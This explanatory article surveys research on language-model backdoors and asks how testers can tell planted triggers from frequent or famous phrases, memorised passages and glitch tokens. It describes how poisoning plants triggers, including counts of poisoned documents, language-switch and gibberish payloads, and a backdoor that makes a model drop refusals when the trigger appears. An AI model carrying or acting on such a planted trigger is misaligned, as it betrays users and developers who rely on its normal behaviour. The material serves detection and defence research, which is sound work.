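# Distinguishing backdoor triggers from frequent or famous phrases in language model tests

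## What is a backdoor trigger, and what would count as a false one?

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that training has tied to a specific input and that stays hidden until that input appears. The input is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. Most triggers that researchers study are short phrases. But ordinary phrases also change what a model writes, so a frequent or famous phrase can look like a trigger in a test even when nobody planted one.

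A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next in the training documents. This teaches the model harmful patterns as well as useful ones. For example, if German follows a certain phrase in the training documents, the model becomes more likely to produce German after that phrase.

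An attacker who can write some of the training data can therefore teach the model a pattern. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) inserted the Latin-looking words "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" at a random point in each of a set of ordinary documents and replaced the next 300 tokens with their German translation. They then resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open model, on a mixture of these poisoned documents and clean ones, and the model began to switch to German after the phrase. In a larger experiment, where the trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish, 250 poisoned documents were enough for every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

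Much of the evidence on language switching comes from a model with a similar backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, which acquired a nine-token Latin trigger in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. When the trigger follows an English passage, the model continues in French. This switch is harmless by design and easy to measure.

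### The conditional rule and its two scores

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the definition as a rule with two branches. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ the text that the model produces and $T$ the trigger:

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$p_b$ is the baseline distribution, the model's normal spread of possible outputs, and $p_t$ is the target distribution. For Gaperon-8B, $p_b$ puts nearly all its weight on English continuations of English text, and $p_t$ puts that weight on French ones. Because the rule concerns distributions, a single French sentence after the phrase is weak evidence of a trigger, and a tester needs many prompts. The rule also simplifies by treating $T$ as one string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) lists attacks in which the trigger is the act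 of fine-tuning the model, or a set of small strings scattered through a conversation.

Two scores measure how well a model fits the rule. Suppose a tester runs 200 English passages through the model twice, once with the phrase added and once without. With the phrase, the model continues 188 passages in French, so the attack success rate is 188/200, or 94%. Without it, the model continues 197 in English, so the clean accuracy is 197/200, or 98.5%. Neither score is very informative alone. For example, a model that answers everything in French has an attack success rate of 100% even though it has no trigger.

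What counts as normal behaviour depends on the task. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but to agree with the user whenever the prompt begins "Quartz ledger:". The attack success rate was close to 1.00 and the clean accuracy was about 0.88. The models scored about the same without a backdoor, so the 0.88 doesn't indicate that the backdoor was affecting prompts without the trigger. Clean accuracy should be compared with that of a similar unpoisoned model, which is seldom perfect.

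Suppose the tester swaps the phrase for a well-known motto and 60 of the 200 passages turn French, which the same formula scores as 30%. The motto could share tokens with the real trigger, or the model could tend to follow it with French for ordinary reasons. Even a very high score would not show which explanation is right. In *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) found a Qwen3-4B safety classifier on which 97% of randomly chosen tokens produced the payload, which was to label a harmful prompt safe. They treat a high success rate as evidence that someone can elicit the behaviour, not as proof of a planted trigger.

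### Frequent, famous and familiar phrases

People call a phrase "common" when it is frequent, famous or familiar, and the difference matters for a test. A frequent phrase occurs many times in the training data. A famous phrase is one that people recognise, such as a motto or a quotation, however often it occurs in the data. A phrase is familiar to a model if the model assigns it a high probability or completes it correctly when given its first words.

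*The Pile* (2021) counted word sequences in Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and found the line "select the forum that you want to visit from the selection below" around 180,000 times. The line is boilerplate from forum software, and hardly anyone would recognise it as a quotation. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) found similar boilerplate among its most frequent sequences, including "edit source" and "read more". A tester who chooses *carpe diem* as a frequent control phrase has probably picked one that is famous rather than frequent.

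A model's familiarity with a piece of text is only loosely related to how frequent the text is. *Memory Dial* (2026) sorted text sequences by how frequent their tokens are in the corpus and measured how improbable each ending was under the model, with lower scores indicating greater familiarity. Under ordinary training, the high-frequency group scored 32.40 and the rare group 36.76, a real but not huge difference. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that models also memorise some rare sequences.

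A planted trigger can itself be familiar to a model, so a tester can't rule out a phrase as a trigger by showing that the model is familiar with it. Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned twelve copies of Phi-4-mini to respond to the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. When given only the formatting marks that come before a user's message, the copies reproduced poisoned training examples, including the trigger, more precisely than clean ones. The models had nearly memorized the trigger, even though it isn't a famous phrase.

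### The "Respond Spanish:" problem

The conditional rule is far too broad. In a blog post about their benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out that a prompt starting with "Respond Spanish:" gets an answer in Spanish. If $T$ is that string and $p_t$ is Spanish text, the rule holds and both scores would be excellent. Asked whether the string is a backdoor, they write, "Mechanistically, it sort of is!" They say a model contains a near-infinite number of such links, and an auditor who searches for backdoors in general will be overwhelmed by false positives.

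They avoid this problem by considering only behaviour that someone has reason to fear. They set "Respond Spanish:" aside because it is not malicious, and they argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants from it. That filter is sensible for an auditor worried about weapons advice or insecure code, but it doesn't help with a language-switching test. The payload in that test is a change of language, which "Respond Spanish:" also produces, and the planted trigger in Gaperon-8B is as harmless as the instruction. For this test, an auditor needs some other property to distinguish the trigger from the instruction.

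Unplanted links between a phrase and a model's behavior can be strange, unlike the effect of a plain instruction, which is easy to understand. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the single word "tomatoes" flipped the output of a downloaded sentiment classifier on 90% of the test reviews, although nobody had poisoned the classifier. The paper counts 315 such "natural backdoors" across 56 normally trained models, most of them image classifiers.

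### Three marks of a genuine trigger

Three properties could distinguish a planted trigger from a frequent or famous phrase: it comes from planted data, the phrase's ordinary use does not explain its payload, and the payload depends on that exact phrase.

**Origin** comes closest to what people mean by "trigger". A phrase is a trigger because training on particular data tied it to a payload. "Respond Spanish:" doesn't qualify because its effect comes from the ordinary meaning of the words. The poisoning doesn't have to be deliberate, since Bullwinkel and colleagues allow for a well-meaning developer who includes poisoned data by accident.

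Yet a phrase can appear in poisoned data without working as a trigger. When Souly and colleagues used 100 poisoned documents instead of 250, the model behaved normally after the phrase. A phrase can also work as a trigger without appearing in the data. In one family of *ToxScreen* models, Hughes and colleagues poisoned prompts with expressions such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", and found that "Joe Biden" also triggered the backdoor, though that string never occurs in the training data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor through the random numbers used in training, even when an outsider can verify that the trainer ran the prescribed algorithm. That construction concerns classifiers and small perturbations of their inputs, not phrases, but it shows that backdoors can be planted in ways that a search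 of the data would miss.

A deeper objection to relying on origin is that the data alone may not reveal it. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto photographs of cats, kept the correct label "cat", and trained an image classifier on them. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the classifier more likely to label it "cat". Somebody looking through the dataset would find only correctly labelled cats in hats. They conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a trigger from a feature that was already there. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example is added to the training set. If a natural feature turns out to be stronger, they see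 no reason for a defence to target the planted one instead. That is reasonable for protecting a classifier, but it doesn't identify which phrase somebody planted.

The auditor often has no data to search. The attacker may have deleted the poisoned samples, or the auditor may work outside the organisation that trained the model, as Hughes and colleagues note. The auditor can check the other two marks with only the model.

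One mark of a backdoor trigger is **an unexplained payload**, meaning a response with no ordinary explanation. This test rules out "Respond Spanish:" because the model is following the words' ordinary meaning. Souly and colleagues chose language switching partly because a model should not change language abruptly and unprompted at any stage of training. But "tomatoes" also passes the test, although nobody planted it. The word may have acquired negative associations from the review site Rotten Tomatoes; Tao and colleagues trace natural backdoors mainly to the composition of datasets. If so, there was an ordinary explanation that the tester missed. This is a standing weakness of the test, because its result depends as much on the tester's imagination as on the model.

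A tester can also mistake a real trigger for an ordinary phrase. Another *ToxScreen* backdoor makes a model write negatively about Elon Musk whenever a prompt concerns him. Many newspapers also write negatively about him, so a reader could easily explain the output without suspecting a backdoor.

**Exactness** is an attractive criterion because a tester can measure it by changing the phrase slightly and checking whether the payload disappears. Souly and colleagues report this as near-trigger accuracy. An instruction still works when reworded, for example as "Answer in Spanish:", but an ideal trigger does not. Real triggers are often less exact. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random fragments of their five-token trigger, a single token set off the payload about half the time in the small model gemma-3-270m, and the vertical bar alone was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical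 Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also activated backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In a Llama-3.1-8B model with the Biden backdoor, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" reached success rates of up to 97%.

An effect that depends on exact wording doesn't prove there is a backdoor either. When asked what it knew about "TheNitrome", OpenAI's older model text-davinci-003 replied with a remark about curry, but it gave a sensible answer when there was a space after "The". The string was a glitch token, a vocabulary entry that sets off erratic output. There was no backdoor, even though the reply had no ordinary explanation. Whether a model recites a memorised passage can also depend on exact wording.

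Researchers disagree about what makes a trigger "false". In the *ToxScreen* search, Hughes and colleagues count every phrase except the planted one as a false positive, however well it works. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept any phrase that sets off the payload, even one that looks nothing like the original, because it reveals a compromised model. Khilar takes a middle position and describes recovering a "trigger-equivalent token", because near-variants may make the exact string impossible to identify. The disagreement can be resolved by looking at what causes the output to change. "Donald Trump" works in the Biden model because of the planted backdoor, so it is an inexact match for a real trigger. In an apparent activation, the phrase changes the output because of its meaning, its usual context or a quirk of the vocabulary. It would have much the same effect if the model had never been trained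 on poisoned data.

### What each mistake costs

An auditor who mistakes an apparent activation for a real trigger may withhold or retrain a clean model, accuse a supplier of sabotage, and send people to look for poisoned documents that do not exist. Backdoored models are presumably rare, so even an accurate test can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 models on a public repository carry a backdoor, and that a test catches 9 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. About 100 of the 109 alarms would be false. Published tests include too few clean models to rule out a 1% false-alarm rate. The scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 10% false-alarm rate would get the same result about one time in four.

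Some false alarms still matter. Tao and colleagues argue that an attacker can exploit a natural backdoor just as well as a planted one, so a trigger like "tomatoes" may be a weakness in the model even if the supplier didn't plant it.

Missing a real trigger does more harm per case than flagging a false one, and the auditor gets no warning of the mistake. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them, and the model still refused when the trigger was absent. An auditor who dismissed the trigger as a familiar Latin phrase would see only those refusals and approve the model. Whoever planted the trigger could then use it against every product built on that model.

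## How can a common phrase change a model's output when nothing was planted?

Ordinary training can make a phrase look like a trigger in three ways. The phrase may open a passage the model has memorised. It may usually appear in texts with a different language, topic or style, which the model then imitates. Or it may be so rare or out of place that the model's predictions go wrong.

### Reciting a memorised passage

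Suppose that *cogito, ergo sum* appears in hundreds of copies of the same French paragraph about Descartes. A model that has memorised the paragraph might reproduce the French text after the phrase, even when the phrase comes at the end of an English text about gardening. A tester looking for a language switch would see the text change from English to French.

The usual definition of memorisation is itself a test. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, split a training passage into a prefix $p$ and the suffix $s$ that follows it. A model $f$ has memorised the suffix if

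$$p \,\|\, s \in D \quad \text{and} \quad f(p) = s$$

Here $D$ is the training data, $p \,\|\, s$ is the string $p$ followed by the string $s$, and $f(p)$ is the text the model produces from $p$ when the software always picks the most probable next token. If the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, it has memorised the number. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call this discoverable memorisation in their survey, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*.

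Carlini and colleagues ran the test on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, and required an exact match over 50 tokens. Models reproduced more passages when the training data contained more copies of them, when the model was larger and when the prompt was longer. Each relationship was roughly logarithmic. For example, a tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to the share of passages reproduced. For the largest model, that share was 33% with a 50-token prompt and 65% with a 450-token prompt. The trends are more informative than these percentages, which are high partly because the sample deliberately over-represented duplicated text.

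A model can also complete a passage it hasn't memorised, for example by continuing a sequence of numbers. To estimate how often this happens, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so most of GPT-Neo's completions came from memory.

In a natural corpus, it is hard to tell whether a model memorised a sentence because it was repeated or because it was simple. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by inserting randomly chosen texts into the training data between 0 and 256 times each. Their 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer copies to memorise a text than their 1-billion-parameter models. An 8-billion-parameter model memorised less when the same copies were spread through 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion.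 Smaller models had forgotten texts by the end of training if the texts appeared only in the first quarter, but retained more than usual if they appeared only in the last quarter. So 200 copies of a phrase may be enough for one model to memorise it but not for another.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether models memorise popular books better than obscure ones, which they expected because other web pages discuss the popular books. With equal numbers of inserted copies, the 1-billion-parameter models showed no noticeable difference and the 8-billion-parameter models only a slight one. This suggests that a model memorises a famous motto mainly because people copy it so often.

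More recent work supports the finding that larger models recite more. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), a Llama model with 1 billion parameters recited less than one with 3 billion trained under the same conditions. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports the same trend for well-known books such as *The Great Gatsby*. It also reports a passage for which the estimated probability of an exact recitation was zero, but the estimated probability of a version within five edits of the original was 0.86. A tester using the exact-match definition would miss that near-verbatim recitation. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes recovering two whole novels almost verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, starting from their opening words.

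Most of these prompts are much longer than a typical trigger. Gaperon-8B's trigger has nine tokens, and because models recite passages more often after longer prompts, they probably seldom do so after only nine tokens. Idioms and mottoes are exceptions because a few words can leave only one likely continuation.

In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) collected 814 English idioms and gave models everything but the last word. They left out idioms with a guessable ending, such as "it's raining cats and dogs", where "cats" alone suggests "dogs". GPT-2 medium completed 44.7% of the rest correctly, and GPT-2 large completed 48.2%. When a model got the ending right, it gave that word an average probability above 0.6. The average was about 0.2 for its predictions on the other idioms and on short extracts from Wikipedia.

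Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Reasoning?*, ran a similar test on newer models in six languages:

| Model | English idioms | German idioms | Korean idioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 80% | 56% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74% | 45% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71% | 59% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 50% | 26% |

The table doesn't reliably show which model can complete the most idioms, because the criteria differed. Aya and Qwen passed if the right token was among their five most probable, whereas DeepSeek and GPT-4o had to produce it in at least one of five attempts. Haviv and colleagues were stricter and accepted only the model's top prediction, so the rise from 48% to 80% doesn't measure progress either. The differences between languages are more reliable, since each model faced the same criterion in every language. They show that a tester can't assume a model can complete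 a phrase just because people can, particularly outside English.

A model can assign a token high probability without having memorized the text. After "Alice's phone number", any competent model will predict "is", but only a model trained on the number will predict the right digits. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, therefore compare a model's probability for each token with that of a reference model trained less on the text. They tested how well this comparison identifies tokens that a model predicts better because the text was in its training data. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, a comparison between two smaller models scored 0.95 at finding these tokens for Pythia-6.9B, while a model's confidence alone scored 0.48.

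A tester can check for recitation by comparing the model's continuations of many different passages, allowing for small differences in wording. A model reciting the Descartes paragraph produces nearly the same French after every English passage. The German in Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents instead translated the text it replaced, which teaches the model to stay on the passage's subject.

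### Imitating the phrase's usual surroundings

A phrase can change the output without leading the model to reproduce a particular passage. *Habeas corpus* tends to appear in legal writing, so a model is likely to follow it with new legal prose. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, describe a related effect called stylistic memorisation, in which the output has the formatting or favourite words of a training text but different content. A phrase can also change the language of the output.

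How strongly a model expects French after a phrase depends on how often French followed that phrase in training. Suppose that a phrase occurs 1,000 times in the training data and that French follows it 400 times. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to French after the phrase. Training penalises the model by $-\log q$ each time French follows and by $-\log(1-q)$ each time something else does, so the total penalty is

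$$L(q) = -400 \log q - 600 \log (1-q)$$

The penalty is smallest where $400/q = 600/(1-q)$, which gives $q = 0.4$ and a penalty of about 673 using natural logarithms. A model that gave French a probability of 0.9 would have a penalty of about 1,424, and training would push the probability back down. A well-fitted model therefore gives French a probability of about 40%. *Efficient Training of Language Models with Compact and Consistent Next Token Distributions* (2024) states the general rule that, once training has converged, the probabilities after a piece of text should match how often each token follows that text in the corpus.

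Suppose an attacker plants a new phrase in 250 documents and follows it with French every time. If the model gives French a probability of $q$ after the phrase, the penalty is $-250 \log q$. This keeps falling as $q$ approaches 1, so a well-fitted model gives French a probability of nearly 100%.

The 40% for the ordinary phrase counts only what follows the phrase, so it is probably far too high for a language-switching test, which puts the phrase after English text. Most of the 400 cases would come from documents that were already in French. Suppose 380 of them do, and the other 620 occurrences of the phrase are in English documents, 20 of which then switch to French. After an English passage, French then follows the phrase in only 20 of 620 cases, or about 3%. The attacker's documents have English before the phrase and French after it, so the rate for the attacker's phrase stays near 100%.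 A real model won't match these rates exactly, because it has seen few English passages like the one in the test and must generalise from others.

Models do follow such counts closely. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 snapshots of models in training, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured the probability that each model gave to words in English sentences absent from its training data. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variation:

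- how common the word is
- how often it follows the preceding few words in the training data
- how similar its meaning is to the words around it

As training went on, the predictions came to reflect longer sequences, up to the study's limit of five words. This suggests that a phrase at the end of a prompt can strongly influence the output, since it supplies the last few words. But 98% is the best case, and the study looked at single English words, not changes of language.

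A phrase can shift a model's prediction toward an output with a similar meaning, even when the two never appear side by side. Michaelov and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers put the word "airplane" before the sentence "I want to become a [blank]." The language model BERT then gave "pilot" a higher probability than it did with no added word or with "table" instead. In the same way, a phrase about Paris could make French somewhat more likely even if it had never preceded a French sentence. Michaelov and colleagues caution that most of the evidence for this effect is correlational.

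### Disrupting the model's predictions

A rare phrase can change the output because the model has learned too little about it. Developers usually train a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, separately from the model and on a smaller dataset. A string that is common in the tokenizer's data gets its own token, but it may hardly appear in the model's training data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) calls such tokens under-trained, or untrained if there is clear evidence that they were absent from the model's training data. They are a main source of glitch tokens like the one in "TheNitrome". *GlitchMiner* (2024) lists repetitive, nonsensical and completely unrelated output among the effects of glitch tokens.

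*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested the entire vocabularies of two models by asking each model to repeat every token, spell it and count its characters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 17.17% of tokens failed at least one test, as did 11.86% in Qwen3.8-27B. Some failures, such as miscounting a word's letters, are mild and wouldn't necessarily derail a prompt. Others are more serious. When a prompt contained "fortawesome" as one word, a model described a game about building forts, but it correctly described a library of icons when the word was split by a space. The paper also cites reports of glitch tokens in recent models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

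They then changed how the tokenizer split the text without changing the text. Breaking each glitch token into smaller pieces fixed about 37% of the failing tokens in Llama and 41% in Qwen. Choosing the best pieces for each token raised the average to 85% across ten models. In those cases the problem was the token rather than the word. A tester who controls the tokenizer could try this on a suspicious phrase. If the effect survives, a glitch token is an unlikely explanation. Losing the effect is less informative, because a planted trigger might also stop working when the model receives it as unfamiliar tokens.

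Glitch tokens explain some payloads better than others. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-13B-chat to repeat the German word "wurden", and it answered with a different German word, "werden". Errors like this, and the garbled output typical of glitch tokens, look nothing like a fluent switch from English to French, but they could easily be mistaken for the output of the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in their larger experiment.

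Even a common word can disrupt a model if it is repeated enough times. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues asked a chat model to repeat one word forever, and it eventually began to write other text, including passages from its training data. According to Xiong and colleagues, this produced up to 150 times as much verbatim training text as typical user queries. Nasr and colleagues suggested that the repetition acts like the marker that separates documents in training. After that marker, a model starts a new document and tends to choose highly probable text, which it has often memorised.

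If that hypothesis is right, an out-of-place phrase could also change the output language. Training data is commonly made of unrelated documents joined end to end in random order, with a marker between them. In a multilingual corpus, a French document will often come straight after an English one, so a phrase that had the same effect as the marker could lead to French without being connected to French. This is speculative, since it extends the hypothesis from repeated words to short phrases. We would also expect such a phrase to lead to many languages, roughly in proportion to their share of the training data, whereas Gaperon-8B's trigger leads to French in particular.

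### Why a strong effect does not prove planting

Models learn planted and unplanted links the same way. The penalty $L(q)$ depends only on what follows the phrase, not on who wrote the documents or why. Suppose a bilingual magazine always prints the same Latin motto between an English article and its French translation. A model trained on enough issues would switch to French after the motto nearly 100% of the time, just as it would if an attacker had planted the motto.

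Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, go further and argue that a backdoor is itself a kind of memorisation. In what they call sample-wise memorisation, a model stores a whole training sample, such as the paragraph about Descartes. In element-wise memorisation, it links an output to an element that many different samples share. The element can be a word, a phrase, a sentence structure or a writing style. For a classifier $M$, an element $e$ and an output label $y_t$, they define the strength of the link by a threshold $\beta$:

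$$P\big(M(x \oplus e) = y_t\big) \ge \beta$$

Here $x$ is an input that lacks the element and would normally get some other label, and $x \oplus e$ is $x$ with the element added. If adding a word makes the model label 90% of such inputs "positive", the model has memorised the word with $\beta = 0.9$.

Wei and colleagues, who weren't studying backdoors, trained some models on exact copies of invented biographies and others on paraphrases that kept the name and facts but varied the wording. They then gave the models only a person's name and asked for facts about that person. When the number of copies was high, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases answered more accurately than the one trained on exact copies. The model seems to have learned a link to the name itself from the paraphrases, but only a particular string of text from the exact copies. Poisoned documents are varied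 in the same way as the paraphrases, since they share little except the trigger and the payload.

Wang and colleagues tested how the link grows with repetition by planting triggers in a set of 6,920 film-review sentences and training BERT to classify them. With 1 to 25 poisoned sentences, the attack success rate stayed below 50%. It reached 89% with about 59 poisoned sentences (0.85% of the set) and 100% when 5% of the set was poisoned.

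They also prove a theorem that points in the same direction. Let $N_e$ be the number of training samples that contain the element, $d$ the number of models that training could produce, $\hat{R}$ the model's error on those samples, and $R$ its error on new ones. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$R < \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\log d + \log(1/\delta)}{2N_e}}$$

Adding copies shrinks the square root, which lowers the limit on the error. Going from 25 to 625 copies divides the square root by five. But the limit is useless for predicting a real network's error, so the experiment is much better evidence than the theorem. BERT has about 110 million parameters, and at 32 bits each, $\log d$ is around 2.4 billion. With 625 copies the square root is still more than 1,000, while an error rate can't exceed 1.

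Studies appear to conflict over whether the number of copies matters or their share of the data. Wang and colleagues define frequency as a share, and the *Hubble* models memorised less when the same copies were part of a larger corpus. Yet Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to backdoor models trained on very different amounts of text. The poisoned documents were a smaller share of the data for their larger models, but larger models also memorise from fewer copies, so the two effects may have roughly cancelled out.

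*Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) also treats backdoors as memorisation. It describes two kinds of altered sequences added to the training data. Some had random changes, and others had a trigger followed by a single token repeated to the end. Models learned the sequences with triggers in fewer passes through the data. One likely reason is that a single rule covers all of them, while random changes have to be learned separately for each sequence. But a repeated token is a much simpler payload than fluent French, so the result may not hold for language switching.

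Wang and colleagues turned their idea into a defence that checks frequency first and then strength. It starts by listing the elements that appear in more than 0.5% of the training samples. In the film-review data, this reduced 15,104 words to 368 candidates, but most were harmless words such as "the", so frequency alone identified very little. The method then adds each candidate to samples that lack it and flags the candidate if at least 85% of those samples change to the same label. Finally, it deletes every training sample that contains a flagged element. Across twelve combinations of dataset and attack, retraining on the remaining data cut the average attack success rate from 93% to 11%.

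Wang and colleagues' method found the planted trigger every time, but on one dataset it couldn't distinguish that trigger from ordinary words. They had planted the meaningless word "tq" in a collection of offensive and inoffensive posts, and the method flagged "tq" along with three slurs that nobody had planted. The slurs were frequent and appeared mostly in posts labelled offensive, so the classifier had learned a strong link between them and that label. Over ten runs, only 26.3% of the flagged words were planted. Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable because removing the slurs did little harm to the classifier. In their results, however, its accuracy on clean posts fell from about 96% to 90%, compared with 94% for a classifier trained with only the poisoned posts removed.

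Nearly all of this evidence comes from classifiers, which choose from a few labels. The only test on a model that writes text used Alpaca-7B, with "Joe Biden" as the trigger and negative answers as the payload. The defence reduced the attack success rate from 44.5% to zero, but Wang and colleagues do not report how many phrases it wrongly flagged.

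## Why test with language switching, and what else makes a model change language?

Researchers who study pretraining backdoors need a payload they can measure before training ends. The most realistic payload would be a jailbreak, where the trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues ruled this out for their pretraining experiments because a model at that stage continues harmful text with more harmful text even without a trigger. They could have measured a jailbreak only after safety training, so they would have had to run every experiment through all the later stages. An unprompted switch from English to German is abnormal even during pretraining, so they could measure it as soon as the model learned it.

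A model that switches language still has to write sensible text, whereas most of the other payloads considered make the output collapse into something trivial, such as gibberish. Language switching is also easy to score objectively. A more capable model doesn't score higher just for being more capable, as it can on a harmfulness scale, where a better-informed answer may count as more harmful.

Language switching is also harmless. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* cites earlier evidence that harmful backdoors can damage a model's behaviour beyond the triggered outputs. Such damage would be a serious drawback in an open model that other people adapt for their own products.

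The drawback for testers is that a change of language has many innocent causes.

### How many poisoned samples a switch takes

Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia-6.9B from a checkpoint halfway through its original pretraining. They varied how often a poisoned batch appeared and how much of each such batch they poisoned, so that poisoned samples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. Runs with very different shares of poisoned data reached similar attack success rates after the same number of poisoned samples.

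The model needed more poisoned samples when they were concentrated in fewer batches. Training updates the weights once per batch, and Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needed more samples because it had fewer updates from which to learn the backdoor. The stage of training mattered little. Four fully poisoned batches produced a high success rate from each of three starting checkpoints, one of them near the end of pretraining. Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly.

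They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on English questions and answers. In the poisoned examples, the trigger followed the question and the answer was in German. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula to these results, where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples:

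$$\text{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

A larger dataset lowers the fraction in brackets, which lowers the success rate. But each poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, which pushes the success rate towards 1. By this formula, if the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, only about five more poisoned examples are needed to keep the success rate the same. The formula is less reliable for absolute numbers. With 1,000 examples, it predicts an 80% success rate at about 32 poisoned ones, fewer than the 50 to 90 the paper reports. The paper cautions that other formulas could fit the data equally well.

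But the number of poisoned samples isn't always decisive. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained any German. The copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, written for other users or for no named user, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the control prompts. Training for longer on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

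They attribute this to the contrast that the ordinary lists provide. Without those lists, nothing in the training data would teach the model to connect German with the name rather than with number lists in general. The poisoned documents in the Pythia experiment already contain a contrast, since the text is English before the trigger and German after it. That may be why the amount of clean data made so little difference there.

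### Planted switches in released models

The largest published test of language-switching backdoors is in a family of open French-English models. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, trained models of three sizes on 2 to 4 trillion tokens each and planted two triggers in all of them. "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" switches the output from English to French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" switches it to German. For each language, the training data contained 25,600 poisoned samples, and each sample appeared once. Godey and colleagues then tested the triggers on 1,000 web documents that were newer than the training data:

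| Model | Switched to French | Switched to German |
|---|---|---|
| Gaperon-1.5B | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| Gaperon-8B | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Gaperon-24B | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The two larger models outperform the smallest, but they differ from each other by only four documents in 1,000 for French and seven for German. The results don't include clean accuracy, so they don't show how often the models switch out of English without a trigger. The 25,600 samples used are about a hundred times the 250 documents that sufficed for the gibberish backdoor, so the results also don't show how few would have been enough.

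*Apertus* (2025) describes a much smaller attempt in another family of open models. The developers wrote 50 conversations in which a user asks a question in English, adds a made-up code string and gets a reply in German. They included each one twice in the pretraining data, keeping the number low to limit side effects. They wanted to test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant.

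Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (*LLM Forensics*, 2026) could not reliably trigger the switch in early tests of the released models. They think this is probably because there were so few poisoned examples. Post-training could also have removed the backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo on German questions with English answers, and 100 of these examples were enough to bring the attack success rate below 30%.

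### Foreign words in the prompt

An English passage that ends with *c'est la vie* may continue in French because more French usually follows French words. A tester who tries this phrase could therefore see an unpoisoned model switch languages.

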